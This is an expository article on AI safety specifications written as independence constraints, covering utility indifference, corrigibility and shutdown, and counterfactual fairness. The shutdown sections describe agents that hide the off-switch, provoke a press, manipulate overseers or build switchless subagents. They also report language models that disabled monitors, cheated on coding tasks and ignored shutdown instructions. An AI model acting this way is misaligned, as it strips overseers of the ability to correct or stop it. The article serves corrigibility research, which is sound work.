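# Safety specifications written as independence constraints, and the limits of reasoning about them

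## Independence, conditional independence and causal models

An independence constraint requires that one quantity not depend on another. Several proposals for making AI systems safe or fair take this form, as do older rules, such as the rule that a lender's decisions should not depend on an applicant's race. "Not depend" can mean several things, and a system can satisfy one meaning while violating another. Probability theory and the theory of causal models define each meaning exactly.

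Suppose a bank runs an AI assistant that talks with customers about money and decides whether to offer each one a loan. The bank sets three requirements. First, the assistant's utility, the score it chooses its decisions to maximise, should not depend on whether somebody presses its off-switch. Otherwise it has a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. Proposals for "utility indifference" aim at this requirement. Second, its decision should not depend on the customer's protected attribute, such as race, which is the concern of "counterfactual fairness". Third, it should gain nothing by changing what the customer believes, which is the aim of "path-specific objectives".

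Six letters stand for the quantities involved.

| Letter | Quantity | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| D | the decision | 1 if the assistant offers a loan, 0 if not |
| B | the button press | 1 if somebody presses the off-switch |
| S | the protected attribute | the customer's group, 0 or 1 |
| Z | the delicate state, a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence | the customer's beliefs |
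| U | the utility | the assistant's score |
| Y | a true outcome | 1 if the customer would repay |

Each is a random variable with finitely many possible values. In general definitions, X, Y and Z stand for any variables, as in the mathematical literature. In discussions of an AI system, Y and Z have the meanings given in the table.

### Independence in a table of probabilities

X and Y are independent, written X ⊥ Y, if p(x, y) = p(x)p(y) for all their values: learning Y leaves the probabilities of X where they were. The conditional version asks for the same thing among cases that share a value of Z. Guo, Yeung and Guo (2026), in *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence*, define X ⊥ Y | Z by the equation

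p(x, y, z) = p(x|z) p(y|z) p(z)

for every x and y and every z of positive probability. Each letter may also stand for a group of variables.

Suppose the assistant has dealt with 100 customers, 50 from each group (the numbers are invented).

| Group and outcome | Loan offered | No loan | Share offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0, would repay | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| S = 0, would not repay | 2 | 8 | 20% |
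| S = 1, would repay | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| S = 1, would not repay | 6 | 24 | 20% |

Group 0 gets offers 68% of the time (34 in 50) and group 1 gets them 44% of the time (22 in 50), so D and S are dependent. But among customers who would repay, the rate is 80% in both groups, and among those who would not, it is 20% in both. Hence D ⊥ S | Y. If the bank requires that the assistant's decision "not depend" on the protected attribute, the assistant fails the requirement if the bank meant D ⊥ S and meets it if the bank meant D ⊥ S | Y.

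Conditioning can create a dependence as well as remove one. Let the attribute S and the button B be independent fair coin flips, and let the decision D be to offer a loan exactly when they differ. The probability of an offer is 1/2 given S alone or B alone, so D ⊥ S and D ⊥ B, but S and B together determine D. An audit that checked S and B separately would pass this assistant. Such triples, which are pairwise independent although any two variables determine the third, are also a main building block of *Undecidability of Network Coding, Conditional Information Inequalities, and Conditional Independence Implication* (Li, 2022).

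### Entropy and conditional mutual information

It helps to have a number for how much one variable reveals about another. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

For a fair coin this is −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1 bit, and for a constant it is 0. Two further quantities come by subtraction. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y) = H(X, Y) − H(Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Conditional mutual information,

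I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y, Z),

is the number of bits that Y reveals about X to someone who already knows Z. Without a Z, it reduces to the plain mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a copy of it. The pair is equally likely to be heads-heads or tails-tails, so H(X, Y) = 1. Then H(X|Y) = 1 − 1 = 0 and I(X;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1, which means that observing Y provides the whole bit. If Y were a separate toss of a second fair coin, H(X, Y) would be 2, H(X|Y) would be 1, and I(X;Y) would be 0. Now suppose Y is again a copy of X, and the observer already knows Z, another copy. Both H(X|Z) and H(X|Y, Z) are 0, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0. Y still always equals X, but it adds no information about X once Z is known.

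Conditional mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X ⊥ Y | Z. As Guo and colleagues point out, this lets one replace tedious work on distributions with algebra on entropies. In the loan table I(D;S) is about 0.043 bits and I(D;S|Y) is 0. The two-coin assistant has I(D;S) = 0 but I(D;S|B) = 1. The chain rule keeps the accounts:

I(D; (B, S)) = I(D;B) + I(D;S|B) = 0 + 1 = 1.

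Functional dependence is a special case of conditional independence, because a variable can appear on both sides of ⊥. Y ⊥ Y | X holds exactly when Y is a function of X. Given x, the probability that Y equals y and also equals y is just p(y|x), but the definition requires it to be p(y|x) × p(y|x). A number equal to its own square is 0 or 1, so Y is certain once X is known. The same result follows from entropies, since I(Y;Y|X) = H(Y|X), which is zero exactly when X determines Y.

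Guo and colleagues show that an independence statement between two overlapping groups of variables splits into a functional dependence for the shared variables and an ordinary independence for the rest. Suppose the bank writes (D, Y) ⊥ (S, Y), hoping to constrain decisions and outcomes across groups. The statement splits into D ⊥ S | Y, which the bank may well want, and a requirement that Y be constant, which means that either every customer would repay or none would.

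### Structural causal models

The definitions so far concern how often things occur together, so they cannot express what the assistant would have decided if a customer had belonged to the other group. Expressing that requires a model of how the values come about.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as having four parts: background variables that the model leaves unexplained (the noise), the variables of interest, an equation that computes each variable of interest from its direct causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. The causal diagram has an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes. If the noise terms are independent of one another and the diagram has no cycles, the diagram also implies a set of independence statements. *A Pair of Bayesian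 Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (Li, 2024) gives the rule: each variable is independent, given its direct causes, of every other variable that is not downstream of it. The loan table fits the diagram S → Y → D, which implies D ⊥ S | Y.

Now let N₁ and N₂ be separate fair coins, let T be 1 if an application arrives in the morning and 0 if it arrives in the afternoon, and take three equations:

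- S = N₁
- T = N₂
- D = 1 if S = T, and 0 otherwise

This assistant offers loans to group 1 in the morning and to group 0 in the afternoon. The example is adapted from one that Ibeling and Icard (2021) use to illustrate their definitions in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*.

The intervention do(S = 1) replaces the first equation with the constant S = 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The assistant makes an offer whenever T = 1 under do(S = 1) and whenever T = 0 under do(S = 0), so it makes an offer half the time under either intervention. The counterfactual D_s is the decision that would result in a particular case if S were set to s while the noise terms N₁ and N₂ kept their actual values. To compute it, we replace the equation for S and evaluate the remaining equations with those values.

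| S | T | D | D with S switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, and half of each group gets an offer, so the decision carries no information about the attribute (D ⊥ S). But the last two columns differ in every row, so every customer would have received a different decision if they had been in the other group.

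If the third equation is replaced with D = T, the assistant ignores S altogether. The observed distribution of S and D stays the same, with probability ¼ for each of the four combinations. A randomised experiment on S would not distinguish the two assistants either. Both models fit the diagram S → D, although D does not depend on S in the second, and *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proves that two models with the same diagram and the same observed distribution give the same results under every intervention. Counterfactuals also depend on the joint distribution of the results of different interventions when the noise is the same. The probability that D would be 1 with S = 1 and 0 with S = 0 is ½ under the morning rule and zero under D = T.

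Here a log of arrival times is enough to reveal the rule, because I(D;S|T) is a full bit. In general, there may be no such log. Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers, which they call seeing, doing and imagining, and prove that for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower layer do not determine the answers at a higher one. Ibeling and Icard add that no statistical test can verify any assumption strong enough to justify, in general, inferring counterfactuals from experiments. A developer has one advantage over an outside auditor, because the equation for D is the developer's own program and can be rerun with the same random seed and a different S. This does not make it easier to find the equations for the rest of the customer's file, such as those for how schooling and income would have differed.

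D can also carry information about S even when changing S would not change D. Suppose the customer's district C is decided by a fair coin flip, each group lives in its own district (S = C), and the assistant decides by district (D = C). D then reveals S completely, but switching S while leaving C alone changes no decision. So neither "D carries no information about S" nor "changing S would not change D" implies the other. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the counterfactual requirement and D ⊥ S are nearly equivalent. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that for any predictor satisfying D ⊥ S, one can find a causal model that fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair. The morning rule is an example, and Silva is right that the two conditions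 are not logically equivalent.

In *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), an agent's decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy. The policy supplies the equation: it is a rule that maps what the agent observes, and perhaps some private randomness, to a decision. Without a policy there is no joint distribution, so D ⊥ S is neither true nor false. An independence constraint on an AI system is therefore a test that a policy passes or fails in a given environment.

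The bank's three requirements need different parts of this framework. The off-switch requirement compares only the average of U with and without a button press, so it is weaker than full independence. The requirement on the protected attribute has the two readings just described. For the third requirement, Everitt and colleagues use a nested counterfactual, which no table of frequencies contains. It is the utility that would result if the decision stayed the same but Z took the value that some other decision d would have given it.

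### The implication problem

A specification usually contains more than one constraint, and constraints have consequences together that none of them has alone. Suppose the bank knows that D ⊥ S | Y and also that the two groups repay at the same rate, S ⊥ Y. By the chain rule,

I(S; (Y, D)) = I(S;Y) + I(S;D|Y) = 0 + 0 = 0.

D alone contains no more information about S than Y and D do jointly, so I(S;D) = 0 and therefore D ⊥ S. In the loan table, D and S are dependent only because the groups repay at different rates. However, D ⊥ S and D ⊥ B do not together imply D ⊥ (S, B). The two-coin assistant is a counterexample because it satisfies both premises but violates the conclusion.

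The general task is called the implication problem. Its input is a number k of variables X₁, …, X_k and a list of triples of index sets (I₀, J₀, K₀), …, (I_m, J_m, K_m), where X_I stands for the group of variables whose indices lie in I. The question is whether

X_{I₁} ⊥ X_{J₁} | X_{K₁} and … and X_{I_m} ⊥ X_{J_m} | X_{K_m} together imply X_{I₀} ⊥ X_{J₀} | X_{K₀}

for every joint distribution of the k variables with finitely many values. In the version that Li states, the three sets in each triple have no members in common. Makowski (2024), in *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities*, lets them overlap, so that functional dependences can appear directly as premises, and puts a ceiling on the number of values each variable may take. Li's version has no ceiling, and Li proved it undecidable: no single algorithm answers every instance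 correctly.

These results concern random variables in general. Applying them to a safety specification, with its requirements as the premises, is an inference, and it covers only requirements that are conditional independence statements. A designer can ask whether those requirements imply the desired guarantee and whether they also imply something unwelcome. For example, D ⊥ S | Y and S ⊥ Y together imply D ⊥ S, which may be the guarantee the designer wants.

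The simplest unwelcome consequence is a decision that never varies. Let S now be the list of attributes containing everything the assistant sees about a customer. The bank's auditors want each decision to be reproducible from S, so D must be a function of S and H(D|S) = 0. Its privacy officers want the decision to reveal nothing about S, so I(D;S) = 0. Since H(D) = H(D|S) + I(D;S), it follows that H(D) = 0, and the assistant must offer a loan to everyone or to no one. If the auditors allow the assistant to randomize, the decision can vary, but only by chance and independently of S.

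Causal constraints can have the same effect for a different reason. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) considers a college that sees each applicant's race and test score. The college must admit applicants with a given race and score at the same rate as if their race had been different and had changed their score through its effect on educational opportunity. Some combination of race and score has the highest chance of admission. Under the constraint, this chance equals the average chance those applicants would have had in the other group, and an average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it is the maximum. If those applicants could have had any score in the other group, then everyone in that group has the maximum chance. Any remaining applicant's chance is also an average over that group, so it is the maximum too.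 The college must therefore admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their preparation.

The conclusion depends on its "if" condition. If race changed everyone's score by the same number of points, the college could set two thresholds that many points apart and still comply, although Nilforoshan and colleagues expect real effects to be far less regular. They also consider giving the college each applicant's age, which race does not affect. The constraint then allows admission to depend only on age.

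## Utility indifference and shutdown

The bank's off-switch requirement goes back to a problem that *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies in a small formal model. An agent that maximises almost any utility function scores higher if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. A simple machine cannot act on that reason, but a more capable one might disable the shutdown code, guard the shutdown button, talk people out of pressing it, or build other agents that have no button.

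Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to shut it down. They study the button as the simplest case, and they ask for a utility function that gives the agent:

1. a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button
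2. no reason to prevent the press
3. no reason to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way
4. a reason to build subagents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands
5. otherwise, the same aims as its normal utility function.

They knew of no utility function that met all five.

### Why a fixed reward for shutting down fails

In the model, the agent takes a first action A, the programmers then press the button (B = 1) or leave it alone (B = 0), and the agent takes a final action. A function U_norm scores the normal task, and a function U_off rewards shutting down. The obvious design uses U_norm if B = 0 and U_off if B = 1. The agent's behaviour then depends on how much utility it gets from a shutdown. Suppose the bank's assistant has three possible first actions (the numbers are invented).

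| First action | Chance of a press | Utility without a press | Expected utility if a shutdown is worth 2 | Expected utility if a shutdown is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 6 | 15 |
| Hide the button | 10% | 9 | 8.3 | 10.1 |
| Offend customers until staff press it | 90% | 9 | 2.7 | 18.9 |

The assistant hides the button if a shutdown is worth 2 and offends the customers if it is worth 20. Soares and colleagues prove in general that a low enough shutdown value makes it worthwhile to sacrifice some task performance to make a press less likely, and that a high enough value makes it worthwhile to do so to make a press more likely. They consider the second case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get its programmers to press it. In the table, any shutdown value between 7.75 and 10.25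 would keep the assistant from interfering. But that range narrows if the assistant can interfere with less loss to the task, and as the loss approaches zero, only the value 10 remains.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same sensitivity to an exact reward value in a simulation. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a "stop petrol cars" button, after which it loses 2 for each. An electric car earns 1 at any time. The agent can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press, and it lobbies for a later one. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. Of the seven values tried, only a reward of 2 stopped the lobbying. Designers must set this value before the agent starts, because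 if people choose it when they press the button, the agent can lobby to influence their choice.

### The compensating term

Stuart Armstrong's solution is to let the agent compute the balance itself. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would take control of the detonator or of the person, unless it were indifferent to the explosion. The version that Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse achieves indifference by adding a compensating term C to the shutdown utility:

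U = U_norm if B = 0, and U = U_off + C(a) if B = 1, where

C(a) = E[U_norm | B = 0, a] − E[U_off | B = 1, a].

Here E[… | B, a] is the average the agent expects after first action a, with or without a press. If the assistant leaves the button alone, it expects 10 without a press and 2 with one, so C = 8 and a press also brings 2 + 8 = 10. If it hides the button or offends customers, it expects 9 without a press and 2 with one, so C = 7 and it gets 9 either way. Leaving the button alone is now the best action. The assistant still has a reason to obey after a press, because its first action has already fixed C. If it left the button alone, shutting down brings 2 + 8 = 10, while refusing brings only 0 + 8 = 8 if refusing is worth 0 under U_off.

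Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

E[U | a] = P(B = 0 | a) E[U_norm | B = 0, a] + P(B = 1 | a) (E[U_off | B = 1, a] + C(a)) = E[U_norm | B = 0, a].

The probability of a press has dropped out. The agent chooses its first action as if nobody were ever going to press the button.

A later note, *indifference utility functions*, uses a different baseline. Its compensation is the old utility expected if somebody presses the switch and the change fails, minus the new utility expected if somebody presses it and the change succeeds. This makes the assistant's expected utility after a press the same whether the change succeeds or fails. The choice of baseline matters when a press is evidence about the assistant's circumstances. If staff press mostly on days when business is bad anyway, this version gives the assistant its bad-day average after a press, so its utility still has a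 lower mean on those days. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, also describes an indifferent agent for a related problem, in which an agent still learning its values from people has a motive to manipulate what they teach it.

### Equal means without independence

The compensating term makes E[U | B = 1, a] equal to E[U | B = 0, a] for every first action a. This is mean independence of U from B given A, which is weaker than U ⊥ B | A because only the average of U must be the same with or without a press, and the rest of its distribution may differ. Suppose the assistant's utility is 0 or 20 with equal probability without a press, and always 10 with one. Both averages are 10, so the assistant is indifferent. But anyone who sees the utility can tell whether somebody pressed the button, since only a press produces a 10. If a press has probability ½, then I(U;B|A)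 is one bit, the maximum for a binary B.

Mean independence and full independence can differ only if U can take at least three values. If U can take only two, its average determines its whole distribution, so the two conditions are equivalent.

Equal means are enough for an agent that maximises expected utility, because nothing else about the distribution of U affects its choice. But those means are based on the agent's own beliefs. If the assistant expects a shutdown to be worth 2 and it turns out to be worth 5, the average utility in the logs will be 13 after a press and 10 without one. An auditor would conclude that the assistant gains from a press, although the assistant never expected to. The means must also be equal for every action available to the agent, including actions it never takes, which no log of its behaviour covers.

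Results on the implication problem alone do not settle what a set of mean-independence constraints implies. Even symmetry, the simplest rule, fails for mean independence, although X ⊥ Y always implies Y ⊥ X. In the example above, the average of U is 10 whatever B is, but the average of B is 1 when U is 10 and 0 otherwise. A designer who writes the off-switch requirement as U ⊥ B | A therefore assumes more than the compensating term ensures, and may derive guarantees that the agent does not meet.

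### What an indifferent agent neglects

Since E[U | a] equals E[U_norm | B = 0, a], nothing that happens after a press affects the agent's choice of first action. Suppose maintaining the off-switch lowers the assistant's utility by 0.1. Without maintenance, a press does nothing, and the shutdown utility falls from 2 to 0. But the compensating term C then rises to 10, which cancels the loss, so the assistant gets 10 if it neglects the switch and 9.9 if it maintains it. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work, lists the switch's existence and function among the things the AI should want to preserve, even if it can modify itself, but the compensating term gives it no reason to preserve them.

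Subagents raise the same difficulty. The indifferent agent will build a helper without an off-switch if doing so takes slightly fewer resources than building one with a switch. Holtman reports that Soares and colleagues proved their designs fail to meet their requirement on subagents.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that very little can change the behavior of such an agent. In CIRL games, an agent learns what a human wants from the human's instructions. One option is worth 1 to the human, and another is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the agent count the large loss as a large gain. A working off-switch protects the human, who orders the safe option and then a shutdown. The human gets 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

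Carey then adds a route around the state in which the button works, and sets the reward for shutting down equal to what the agent would expect on reaching that state. If the detour slightly lowers the agent's reward, the agent goes to the button and the human still averages 0.9. If the detour slightly raises it, perhaps because the button's parts are useful elsewhere, the faulty agent takes the detour. No set of instructions then gives the human a positive expected result, because a 5% chance of losing 50 is an expected loss of 2.5 and the human can gain at most 2. Carey points out that the same games apply to an agent that can remove its own shutdown mechanism or leave it out of a successor.

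Mean independence given A does not rule out the detour, because it compares what happens with and without a press after the same first action, and the detour is a different first action. Carey considers compensating the agent so that it is indifferent between going to the button and avoiding it, but this often leaves its choice undefined. If the human breaks ties, the agent must defer whenever its action could change the chance of a shutdown, which undermines the point of giving it autonomy.

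Holtman proposes a balancing term and proves that the resulting agent meets all five desiderata, including the one on subagents, in a large class of "non-hostile universes". But three years later, Carey and Everitt write that no algorithm satisfies all of Soares and colleagues' criteria. These claims can both be true, because Carey and Everitt use the informal definition of corrigibility, which also covers deception and the repair of safety measures. Holtman also points to a later case in which an agent satisfies every formal desideratum and is still less corrigible than one would like.

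### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt propose a test of behaviour in place of a condition on incentives. They call a policy shutdown instructable if it has three properties:

- Obedience: under the intervention do(B = 1), the agent and any subagents shut down with certainty.
- Vigilance: the person requests a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, letting the agent continue is worse for them than shutting it down.
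- Caution: shutting the agent down leaves the person with an expected utility of at least 0, the neutral level. Without this property, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Such a policy provably leaves the person at or above the neutral level on average. A weak version requires obedience only in situations that actually arise. None of these properties is an independence constraint, and obedience is closer to the opposite, since it requires the shutdown to depend on the request.

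Their Proposition 16 gives conditions under which utility indifference produces a weakly instructable policy:

1. Whenever the agent's first decisions maximise the normal reward it expects if no request comes, the person stays vigilant.
2. After any such first decisions, the agent is still able to obey every request that arises.
3. Under every policy, a request and the absence of a request both have positive probability.
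4. Every policy is cautious.

If these hold, a large enough penalty for failing to shut down after a request makes the agent obey. The proof is short. Indifference leads the agent to maximise its normal reward as if no request were coming, condition 1 implies that an agent doing this is vigilant, and condition 2 ensures that it still has an obedient continuation, which the penalty leads it to choose. Carey and Everitt call the first two conditions a "bridging assumption". These two conditions already assume most of what a designer wanted the off-switch to secure, namely that the agent does not mislead its overseer and does not build helpers that ignore the switch.

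Condition 1 fails in the following example. A person is equally likely to want shutdown or continuation and, unless manipulated, requests what they want. The agent can manipulate them first, after which they may fail to request a shutdown they want. Manipulation raises the agent's normal reward when no request comes, so an indifferent agent manipulates the person and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. If the person wanted a shutdown but failed to request it, their utility is −4. Their average utility is −¼, which is worse than the neutral level. This happens even though the agent is obedient and gains nothing from the request itself, because manipulation has made the person's requests an unreliable guide to what they want.

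Carey and Everitt also examine causal indifference, a kind of path-specific objective that scores a policy under do(B = 0) and do(B = 1) instead of conditioning on B. It gives the agent a reason to keep its subagents obedient, but in this example it selects the same manipulative policy.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) keeps the idea of indifference but changes when the agent receives its reward. The agent is first given the ability to refuse any shutdown or change of goal without any loss. Its reward for an action is then the value it predicts the action would have under its original goal if it refused, plus a small bonus δ if it actually accepts. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and gives no weight to later rewards.

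Suppose the direct route to a target is worth 10 to an agent if it refuses shutdown and 5 if it accepts, while a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9. Under the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses shutdown. With δ = 0.1, the direct route is worth 10.1 if the agent accepts shutdown and 10 if it refuses, and the detour is worth at most 9.1.

This is also an independence constraint, and it is stronger than Armstrong's. The state and the chosen action determine the reward, so it is fully independent of whether a shutdown request follows. Hudson defines corrigibility as a causal constraint, which requires that an agent's best actions stay the same if requested updates never take effect. Hudson proves that the transformed goal meets this definition, with no loss of performance before the first request, if the original goal places no value on the agent's goals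 as such and the environment responds the same way to the agent's actions whatever the agent's goal is.

The transformation does not rule out Carey's profitable detour, though. If disabling the signal were worth 10.2 in itself, the transformed agent would still disable it, because apart from accepting updates it acts to achieve its original goal. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block a shutdown as a side effect. An extension to subagents penalises actions that create incorrigible agents, but it requires a list of those actions.

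Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. Models that knew they could disable the monitor did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. The transformed goal made them accept correction, but they still cheated in 92% of cases.

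Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, abandons indifference and instead ranks the agent's aims. The paper starts from the proposition that no single reward whose discounted sum an agent maximises can satisfy all five desiderata in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, shutting down earns 0 for ever, some catastrophic states earn a positive reward, and a "rewire" action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one. The agent then resists shutdown whenever it expects to earn anything by continuing, and rewires itself whenever it can. The shutdown part of this argument does not apply to Armstrong's agent, because fixing the shutdown reward at 0 rules out compensation. The rewiring part applies if that agent values whatever its reward channel will later deliver.

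Nayebi's alternative sums five terms with descending weights: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. If the task utility lies between −1 and 1, and every nonzero penalty for irreversible effects is at least ½, then weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy the conditions of Nayebi's theorem. An agent that acts without waiting for approval loses 20 points on deference (from +10 to −10) and can gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 elsewhere. The agent therefore always waits, but, as Carey noted, an agent that asks before every action has little autonomy.

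The five terms still add up to a single number. The design avoids the no-go proposition because deference outweighs everything else and because the one-round game in the theorem has no rewire action. Nayebi bounds the effect of errors in learning the terms, but proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility.

The ranking as a whole is not an independence constraint, since it makes utility depend heavily on whether the agent defers. But one term resembles such a constraint, because it penalises any change in the probability that the off-switch works between before and after the agent's move. The penalty is an absolute value, so it applies to an agent that repairs a broken switch as well as to one that damages it, whereas Soares and colleagues want the switch repaired.

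*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) traces the difficulty to an independence assumption. If a person's preferences about shutdown and about the task do not depend on each other, utility is the sum of the task's value and a fixed amount for shutting down. A positive amount gives the agent a reason to shut down when nobody has asked it to, and a negative amount gives it a reason to stay on when somebody has asked it to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues avoid both problems by making the preference about shutdown depend on the instruction, and by ensuring that no amount of task value can outweigh that instruction. The independence they remove is in the structure of preferences, not in probabilities.

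They also argue that a robot must allow for incomplete human preferences. Someone forced to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently on different days, and will look irrational to a robot that expects a consistent ranking. The robot then has less reason to defer to that person.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving the agent itself incomplete preferences. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the agent has preferences only between histories of the same length, so it does not rank a short life against a long one. In practice, training rewards the agent for high entropy in history length. If an agent can live for two steps or five, it should choose each half the time, which gives one bit of entropy. The reward concerns the distribution of a single variable, history length, so it is not an independence constraint.

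Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up any benefit from running longer, however large. That is true, but the same property stops a large reward from giving the agent a reason to delay its shutdown. The property does not stop the agent from taking a detour that earns a bonus whatever the history's length, since the agent does have preferences among histories of equal length.

More broadly, Thorstad argues that the problem needs restating. Arguments about existential risk depend on whether an agent shuts down on request, without trying to prevent the request, when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about human preferences will respond to it. Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown. In one test of thirteen language models, the three most capable ignored an announced shutdown in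 88% to 95% of runs to finish a list of maths problems. But the task involved no significant harm, and in a follow-up with three leading models, clearer instructions on how to shut down eliminated the resistance.

The restated problem drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage such a request. For an expected-utility maximiser, the equality of means then becomes a requirement that E[U | B = 1, a] be at least E[U | B = 0, a] in catastrophic circumstances. This is no longer an independence constraint, and it is easier to satisfy because any large enough reward for shutting down will do. But a large reward also led the bank's assistant to offend its customers. A designer would need a further condition on how the agent brings about the request, to permit an honest warning without encouraging provocation.

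## Counterfactual fairness and the independence statements it implies

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave the bank's second requirement its best-known causal definition. Let X be everything in a customer's file except the protected attribute S. A decision D is counterfactually fair if

P(D_s = d | X = x, S = s) = P(D_{s′} = d | X = x, S = s)

for every decision d, every file x and every pair of groups s and s′.

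The left side is the probability of decision d for a customer in group s with file x, and the right side is the probability of d for the same customer if they had belonged to group s′. Both sides have the same conditions after the bar, so they compare the customer with their counterfactual self, not with actual members of group s′. The file is only evidence about the customer, and it may change when the group changes. To compute the right side, we infer the customer's noise terms from x and s, set S to s′, and recalculate the file and then the decision.

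Suppose the file contains a credit score X = N − 40S, where S is the customer's group (0 or 1) and N is everything else about the customer. A customer in group 1 with a score of 580 has N = 620, and would have scored 620 in group 0. An assistant that makes an offer whenever X is at least 600 turns this customer down but would have made an offer had they been in group 0, so it is unfair even though it never uses S. An assistant that makes an offer whenever X + 40S is at least 600 is fair, because X + 40S equals N, which doesn't depend on the customer's group. Kusner and colleagues describe a similar case in car insurance, where race affects who buys red cars but not who has accidents. In a linear model, predicting accidents from the car's colour alone is unfair, but adding race as a predictor makes the prediction fair.

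### Using only what the attribute does not affect

A decision is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that S does not affect, directly or indirectly. Kusner and colleagues prove this by noting that those variables keep their values when S changes, so the decision does too. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a decision that uses an affected variable such as X is also counterfactually fair if the effects of S on the decision cancel out. They do in an assistant's decision based on X + 40S, but in general they will not.

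In practice, S may affect every variable in the file. Kusner and colleagues used records of 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex influenced all of these, which left no observed variable to use. They instead tried predicting from either a hidden variable for the student's knowledge, which they estimated from the scores, or the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all the data, 0.929 with the hidden variable and 0.918 with the unexplained parts. If the assumed causal model was right, making the predictions fair raised the error by about 5% or 6%.

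A designer who knows only part of the causal diagram may not know which variables S affects. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that sorts variables into those S definitely affects, definitely does not affect, and may affect. If nothing in the diagram causes S, the designer can achieve counterfactual fairness as if they knew the whole diagram. The paper assumes that there are no hidden common causes.

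### Response incentives

Maximising utility may give an agent a reason to be unfair. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to S if, for some setting of the noise terms, intervening on S changes the decision. S has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. They prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair exactly when S has a response incentive.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that wants to predict new students' grades accurately. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, but gender does not affect the grade. To find the possible incentives, one deletes the arrow into the decision from any observation that is useless for predicting the utility once the decision and the other observations are known. If a chain of arrows still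 leads from an attribute to the decision, a response incentive on that attribute is possible. In this example, only the arrow from gender is deleted, so there can be an incentive to respond to race but not to gender. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the predictor's access to the high school.

The theorem is about the set of all optimal policies, and a single policy can respond to S and still be fair by the definition above. Suppose the assistant privately flips a fair coin for each customer and makes an offer to group 1 on heads and to group 0 on tails. With the same coin flip, changing the customer's group always reverses the decision. But every customer has a 50% chance of an offer, whatever their group. If this policy is optimal, offers and refusals must be equally good, so always making an offer is also optimal, and that policy does not respond to S.

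### Three strengths of the requirement

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use the coin-flip rule to separate several definitions. Counterfactual invariance is the general requirement that one thing stay the same when an intervention changes another. For example, a program that rates the sentiment of film reviews should give the same rating if a review names a different actor. For the bank, with W standing for some set of recorded variables, the requirement can have three strengths:

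- The same decision for each individual: P(D_0 = D_1) = 1.
- The same distribution of decisions: P(D_s = d | W = w, S = s) = P(D_{s′} = d | W = w, S = s).
- Conditional independence: D ⊥ S | W.

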